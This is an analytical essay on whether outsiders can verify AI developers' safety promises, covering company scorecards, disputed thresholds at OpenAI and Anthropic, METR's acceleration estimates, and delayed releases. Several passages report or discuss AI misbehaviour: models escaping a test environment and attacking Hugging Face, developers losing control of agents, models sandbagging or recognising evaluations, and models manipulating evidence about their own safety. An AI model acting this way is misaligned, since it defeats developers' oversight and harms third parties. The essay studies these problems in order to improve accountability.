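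A zero for protecting model weights, which eleven companies received, means only that the researchers found no public document sufficient to show that the company had kept the promise. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets the same score as a careless one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and that some signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

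Wang and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI no point for having a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published about a year after the cut-off, lists "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security measures. We can't tell from these two documents whether OpenAI set up the programmes after the cut-off or already had them but had not disclosed them in any document Wang and colleagues found.

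The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and tracing AI-generated media, many because they made no audio or visual models for the promise to cover. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory. A high score therefore shows that a company has documented some effort, but not necessarily that it kept the promise.

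Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include accountability measures, such as a report six months later on what each company did to meet each commitment. This wouldn't prove that the reports were true, but a company that didn't publish one would at least be breaking its commitment, and a score of zero would clearly indicate that breach.

### Grading the promises themselves

Other projects grade what companies have written in their frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, and suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing what the others said.

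*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Wang and colleagues had checked whether companies documented what they promised in 2023. This grading compared the promises in each framework with established risk management practice, so a company could keep every promise it made and still score badly. In an earlier assessment, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 recommended AI safety policies and found that none met more than 82% of them.

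Missing evidence is less of a problem when researchers are grading the framework itself. If a framework doesn't mention outside audits, the company hasn't promised them there, even if it commissions some. But a company could ignore its framework completely and still get full marks for it.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker checked whether companies had kept their 2024 promises, which included publishing a framework. In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept them. It is fair to count a missing framework as a breach, because the companies promised to publish one. The group also runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' policies and apparent violations of them.

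The most recent broad scorecard is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Experts gave letter grades to eight companies, including three outside the United States: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Readers can't tell from a letter grade alone whether the experts marked a company down for what it did or for what it failed to disclose. Checking whether a company kept a particular promise still requires examining the individual case.

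### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report with each significant new public release. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free, without publishing any information about safety testing. This date comes from *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

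Google gave two explanations within two days. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card (Google's name for a system card) because the company considered the release "experimental".

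Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after the model, TIME reported. The eight-page card included only a brief section on safety tests, and an AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google updated the card on 28 April, more than a month after releasing the model.

In an open letter released by PauseAI's British branch in late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges. They asked the company to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and other third parties had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is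 no exception".

Nobody disputes that the report was late, but whether Google broke a promise is less clear. The "experimental" label seems a weak defence. According to Wang and colleagues, the version of the White House commitments that Google signed covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. That condition depends on what a model can do, whatever the company calls the release. PauseAI says Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably the most capable model available at the time, and anyone could use it. Google could better argue that "publish a report" allows a delay of a few weeks, but then millions of people could use a model before outsiders learned anything about its risks.

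The claim about testing is much harder to check. Google had earlier refused to confirm whether government agencies such as the institute took part in testing, so its statement in August was new information. But TIME's report on the letter, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, confirmed that the institute did not have access to the model before release. A journalist had to make enquiries to establish this. Google's statement could still be true if the institute tested the model after release, but it doesn't show that the institute could have influenced the decision to release. Outsiders also have only Google's word that its internal tests were complete by 25 March.

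The problem extended beyond Google. Fortune noted that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after first releasing the model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI published the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on time when it released the model in February 2026, and critics drew most of their evidence from that card. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's requirements for such a model include High-standard safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here includes working against the developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

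In a note deep in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording of this requirement was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied to any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It had meant to require them only when a model has that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It promised to make this explicit in future versions.

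The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column on risks, which warns that a model with both abilities could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. The next column lists the safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy. It is reasonable to use the description of a risk to interpret the remedy, and a second table also gives OpenAI's reading some support by listing a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But a reader who looked up what a High rating in cybersecurity required would have found a plain instruction, and OpenAI published its narrower reading only when it launched the model.

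The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required. It said this violated California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear.

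The system card settles one part of this dispute. OpenAI disclosed that it monitored the model's internal use only asynchronously, so its checks came too late to stop a harmful action. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI needed better safeguards and, if OpenAI's own reading is right, whether the model had long-range autonomy.

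Outsiders can't determine from public documents whether the model could work autonomously. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

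The card also includes evidence from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model early. The center observed the model making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. The model was still finding new results after processing 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. These results make it harder to rule out long-range autonomy based on stand-in tests, though they don't show that the model could run a severe cyberattack on its own, which is closer to what OpenAI's definition requires.

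No regulator appears to have announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but over the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges more broadly that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

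### Thresholds that nobody declares crossed

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had declared GPT-5.3-Codex High. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to qualify. It could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

OpenAI had reached the opposite decision about GPT-5.2-Codex, judging that it lacked the operational consistency required for High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI also considers other evidence, so this difference may not have decided the classification. But if OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex below the threshold too, the requirement for misalignment safeguards would not have applied, and a reader comparing the framework with the system card would have found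 nothing wrong.

Companies have an incentive to decide that a model has not crossed the threshold, as Anthropic acknowledged about its old policy. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that from published documents, because a company that gave in to the pressure would report the same result as one that made an honest mistake.

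A sudden jump in a public test score can raise suspicion. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had conducted further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

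A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproven, and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure any of the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Outsiders could tell from the jump in the score what to ask, but they still had to rely on Google for the answer. They usually wouldn't have such a score for an unreleased model.

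The clearest sign that a developer may have crossed a safety threshold without declaring it came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether they had.

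Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, believed that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged some room for dispute. OpenAI's definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and those in this attack may not have been severe enough. The models had also reportedly operated independently for days, which seems to be the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnston therefore asked again where the misalignment safeguards were.

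Outsiders could ask these questions only because the models had attacked another company. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The office also alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

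## Can outsiders tell when a capability threshold has been crossed?

Outsiders could seriously argue that OpenAI's models had crossed a threshold only after the models broke into another company. A model can cross other thresholds without leaving evidence like that. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on how fast the company's models are improving, and much of the evidence concerns models it hasn't released. Outsiders have still studied this threshold unusually closely, because Anthropic gave METR private material behind its February and August 2026 Risk Reports and then let METR staff examine internal data.

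### What would count as crossing it

In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where it determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. To apply this threshold, an outsider would have needed a measure of AI progress going back to 2018 and a way to tell how much a single model could speed up the whole field.

Under the July wording, which is still current, Anthropic can reach the threshold either with models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers or through a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. To meet the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain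 a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

Each condition has a different standard of proof. Anthropic can rely on an expectation for the doubling, but needs plausibility for the cause and likelihood for what comes next. Careful people with the same data could easily disagree about any of these. The only firm number is two, and it is a ratio to a partly hypothetical baseline, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI.

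The policy has no separate early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but it hasn't added any. In its review of the August report, METR uses the phrase "early warning threshold," apparently to mean the acceleration threshold itself, and Zinner reads the phrase the same way.

### February: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

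In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument using some non-public material.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's most important objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which had become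 the main point of dispute by the autumn.

If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluation results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR then updated its review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

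Anyone could have noticed the lack of public reports. But such evidence builds up only after a release, so it comes too late to help decide whether to release a model, and it reveals little about what the model does inside the company.

### August: just under two

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

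The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research anywhere near that precisely. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, and only readers of the private version would have learned that it wasn't sure. Anthropic left out both its reason for leaning lower and its reason for doubt, so the omission wasn't entirely in its own favour, but the reason for doubt mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

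METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR could also rate the catastrophic risk from these models as low without contradicting that finding, because the threshold concerns how quickly more dangerous models may follow.

The cause of the faster progress in 2025 was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced it, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it.

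METR could calculate the 1.97 from figures in the private report, so that document was enough to expose the gap in wording, but it wouldn't have been enough to check the figures themselves. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can test whether the company's reasoning follows from its evidence, but can't easily discover a measurement that the company left out.

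### November: METR's own estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses Anthropic's internal data and the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

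This interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

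METR also had evidence other than benchmarks, most of which Anthropic redacted. Based on all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. It is unclear how far this carries over to open-ended work, where nobody can simply mark an answer right or wrong.

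A rough calculation shows how little these figures settle. Suppose that uncertainty about the true multiple follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiple follows a bell curve. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation on the log scale is (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.159. METR's estimate of 1.9 isn't quite in the middle of its interval on this scale. The middle is the geometric midpoint, √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. The chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 depends heavily on where the curve is centred:

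| Centre | Reason for choosing it | Chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers' models, assuming the same spread on the log scale | About 1% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | About 37% |
| 2.05 | The geometric midpoint of METR's interval | About 56% |

These probabilities are illustrative, not METR's findings. If Anthropic had to declare the threshold crossed whenever a crossing was more likely than not, moving the centre from 1.9 to 2.05 would reverse the answer. The choice of which companies' models to include matters even more.

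### Twice as fast as what?

Even a perfect measurement of METR's multiple wouldn't show whether Anthropic had met its own definition, because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. (Some accounts simplify METR's baseline further. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe the comparison as one with a year earlier.)

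The mismatch could bias the result in either direction. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. If its fastest qualifying period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the multiple falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But if AI was already helping noticeably by early 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that help, and progress is now more than 1.9 times as fast as it would be with unaided research.

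METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore argue that some of this faster progress belongs in the baseline. If the faster pace lasted for three generations of models, the company would have to double a much higher rate of progress to meet the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic reasons this way, because the policy doesn't specify which period it uses as the baseline.

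The cause of any doubling also matters under the policy. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would be responsible for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. That easily satisfies the policy's condition, which requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. But METR described the 80% as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

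Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer who decides how to interpret Anthropic's policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". So outsiders would still have some difficulty telling whether a threshold had been crossed, even if they could see everything that Anthropic sees.

### Why faster researchers don't settle it

One way around the secrecy is to use Anthropic's published figures on its staff's output. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output also rose eightfold. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in all the economic models he considered.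 Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress, as Anthropic's policy points out. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 9-fold progress, which combines 3-fold growth in computing power with a 3-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms must improve 27-fold that year, as much as they normally would in three years.

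Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In her simple model, computing power and research labour are about equally important, and the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress in Anthropic's example becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's lower bound is therefore compatible with progress far below the threshold.

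Cotra thinks the true increase in labour is much larger, perhaps 10-fold, because researchers use up the easy improvements and each new one takes more work. She notes that staff at Anthropic report a similar increase, about 12-fold. But those reports came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures. People can also feel much faster in their own work while the company still has to wait for its training runs to finish.

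Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had worked with the private evidence leaned toward thinking it hadn't, though they were judging the situation in mid-July. Her argument is useful because readers can follow and dispute each step. But it starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, and readers have to take much of the support for that estimate on trust.

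### A declaration based on a forecast

Anthropic declared the threshold met in its share-offering document of 10 November. Zinner's comparison of three versions shows how the account of the evidence changed. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. The 10 November version kept that admission but dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

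There is a good reason to let a company base such a declaration on what it expects from future models, as Anthropic did. Benchmark scores are what Anthropic calls "lagging indicators". By the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. A company that waited for conclusive scores would declare the threshold crossed after the declaration would have been most useful.

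But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions. If Anthropic published a dated forecast, outsiders could eventually compare it with what happened. For now, they can confirm that the company made a declaration and compare it with METR's estimate, which is consistent with the declaration but doesn't prove it.

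### How tests can miss a dangerous ability

Testers can check thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks more directly, by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. A low score is still ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to draw it out, a problem researchers call weak elicitation.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change the chance that a model completes a task. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Better tools, clearer instructions and extra training can also raise the success rate.

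Outside testers rarely have time to compensate when a company's own tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had 10 business days of access and ran a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR called the assessment preliminary. If Anthropic's scores on some of those benchmarks understated the model's capabilities, METR's few tests might not have revealed it.

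A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave more cautiously than in normal use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't solve this problem, because the model can underperform every time. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that it might be underestimating these capabilities or how often its models recognise evaluations. In its policy, it also anticipates AI systems that could manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Outsiders who see only a table of scores cannot detect any of this. They would need at least transcripts of the tests, and probably the ability to run altered versions of the tests.

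Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. If one model scores 98% and its successor scores 99%, the second may be slightly better or vastly better, and the test can't show which. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations are now too saturated to register gains in capability. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan discussed a Claude system card in which all the AI research tests were close to saturation and heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up. When tests are saturated, companies have to rely more on surveys and expert opinion, and METR had already found Anthropic's survey evidence weak in February.

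Even with good test results, an outsider has to judge whether they meet the wording of the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in the August report that its models might provide significant uplift (extra help) to people trying to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, but that they didn't meet its threshold for such weapons. The models might have met the wording that Anthropic replaced in May, which required only significant help, although with a far more destructive kind of weapon. So even an outsider who agreed with Anthropic about what the models could do would have needed to know which version of the threshold to apply.

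### When a developer can't rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The policy in force at the time encouraged this. Anthropic could keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model just below a threshold therefore needed the stronger safeguards, even if nobody could show that it was dangerous. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

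Outsiders have little need to check a developer's admission that it can't rule out a danger. The admission brings extra costs, and a company has little to gain from making it falsely, except perhaps publicity for having a model that sounds powerful. Outsiders can move on to checking whether the safeguards work. They have more reason to scrutinize the opposite claim, that a model is safely below the threshold. A critic can undermine that claim with one convincing example of the model succeeding at a dangerous task, or by finding a serious flaw in the company's argument, without having to prove that the model is above the threshold.

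METR found flaws of this kind in its February review. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, though it believed the risk was very low. If Anthropic had needed to rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, that finding would have required it to produce better evidence or stronger protections. The finding has no consequence when the only question is whether a model has crossed the threshold.

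The figures from November also become easier to use. If Anthropic had to show with 95% confidence that progress had not doubled, it would fail whether the chance of a doubling was 37% or 56%, so outsiders wouldn't have to settle which figure was right. Anthropic could pass by relying on the estimate of 1.4, but it would then have to explain why that estimate was better than the others. Outsiders could assess that explanation much more easily than measure the company's progress themselves.

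Precaution is also hard to apply, because ruling out a capability takes a lot of evidence. If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures, and the tester still has to assume that the model was trying. As benchmarks saturate, developers may become unable to rule out the danger for nearly every new model, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from those that are merely hard to test. Somebody also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because "sufficiently far away" doesn't specify an amount.

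The approach doesn't avoid the need for a firm judgement either. Anthropic had stopped trying to rule out one level of danger when it began upgrading a model to ASL-3, but its policy still required a follow-up assessment during the upgrade to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

It is easier to verify that a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold than to verify that the model has crossed it, but a developer is more likely to admit this uncertainty when the required precautions are not too burdensome. In 2025, the precautions were better filters and security, which Anthropic could provide while still releasing the model. If it had been required to pause for an unknown length of time, it would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that it could rule out the danger. The earlier thresholds with lighter requirements that Anthropic has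 considered adding would therefore suit this approach well.

For automated AI research, Anthropic has instead moved the burden of proof in the other direction. Its 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under its current policy, the company treats the threshold as met only "if we determine" that one of the two routes applies. METR's finding on 5 November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold therefore created no obligation. Any obligation depended on Anthropic's own determination, made five days later and based on forecasts that outsiders couldn't see.

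## Can outsiders tell whether a model was held back for safety?

Outsiders can tell that a developer has delayed a model only if they knew when to expect it, and developers seldom publish release dates. A company can therefore delay a model by three months without outsiders noticing. It can also claim to have delayed a model that it never planned to release earlier.

Even when a model is clearly late, safety is only one possible reason. The model may be disappointing or too expensive to run, or the company may lack the computing capacity to offer it to users. A company can also gain publicity by announcing that it has built something too dangerous to sell. Several of these reasons often apply at once, and the people who made the decision may disagree about which mattered most.

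### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version of it. The company warned that people could use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Outsiders could see what OpenAI withheld and for how long. They could also test whether withholding the model made much difference, because OpenAI had described how it built it. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of about the same size, three months before OpenAI released the original. Publicity was another possible motive for the delay, and many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated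 deliberately, since it may have sincerely overestimated the risk.

Outsiders knew much less about the first Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that chief executive Dario Amodei feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after he decided to hold the model back. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay was about a year counting from Anthropic's spring date, or seven months counting from the summer, when Perrigo says the company finished the model.

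Anthropic had published research on a similar chat assistant in April 2022, so it probably had something to release. But it hadn't announced a release date, and the public heard about the delay only after it was over. Another possible explanation for the delay, besides safety, is that a start-up of roughly 50 people wasn't ready to run a popular product.

Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which would be good evidence of a sincere motive if the company had expected to lose that much. But in summer 2022, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Amodei told the story again on a podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported, and his account has stayed consistent. Anthropic started to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, which also fits his account if the aim was to avoid speeding up the race. But that condition depended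 on what rivals had released, so the end of the delay doesn't show that Claude had become any safer.

### A release date that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's open-weight model is the clearest case of a missed release date. On 31 March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would publish the weights of a new model for anyone to download. In June, he postponed the planned early-summer release and, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open-weight reasoning model again*, attributed the delay to an unexpected technical breakthrough. In July, he postponed it again. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him saying that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He added that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of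 open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) noted that he gave no new date.

The other explanation was competition, since a company has good reason to keep working on a model that would look worse than its competitors'. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips treated the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers of open models. One of them, Moonshot AI, had introduced its Kimi K2 model that same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

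OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second postponement. It also published tests in which it had trained the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The tests support Altman's explanation, though the company could also have spent those weeks improving the model's performance. The June postponement slightly supports his explanation too, because OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety that time, so it wasn't describing every delay as caution.

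### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and offered it only to selected companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release it publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had set no public release date, so outsiders could not identify a delay from a missed date. Before the announcement, they knew the model existed only because Fortune had reported on a data leak in March.

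Anthropic wasn't keeping a promise when it restricted Mythos Preview. It wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyberattacks when it rewrote the policy in February. The restriction therefore shows that Anthropic would hold back a model voluntarily, but not whether it would obey a rule that required it to.

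Outsiders could confirm a good deal about the danger of Mythos because Anthropic gave it to government bodies and other external testers. Organisations that maintain important software also had access and could check the flaws it found in their own code. Outsiders had less evidence about why Anthropic restricted access. The main alternative explanation in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* is that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers, and a wide release would have made the shortage worse. Restricting access also supported high prices and made it harder for rivals to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stratechery also regards warnings of disaster as a habitual part of Anthropic's marketing, but accepts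 that the threat may be real and supports using the model for defence.

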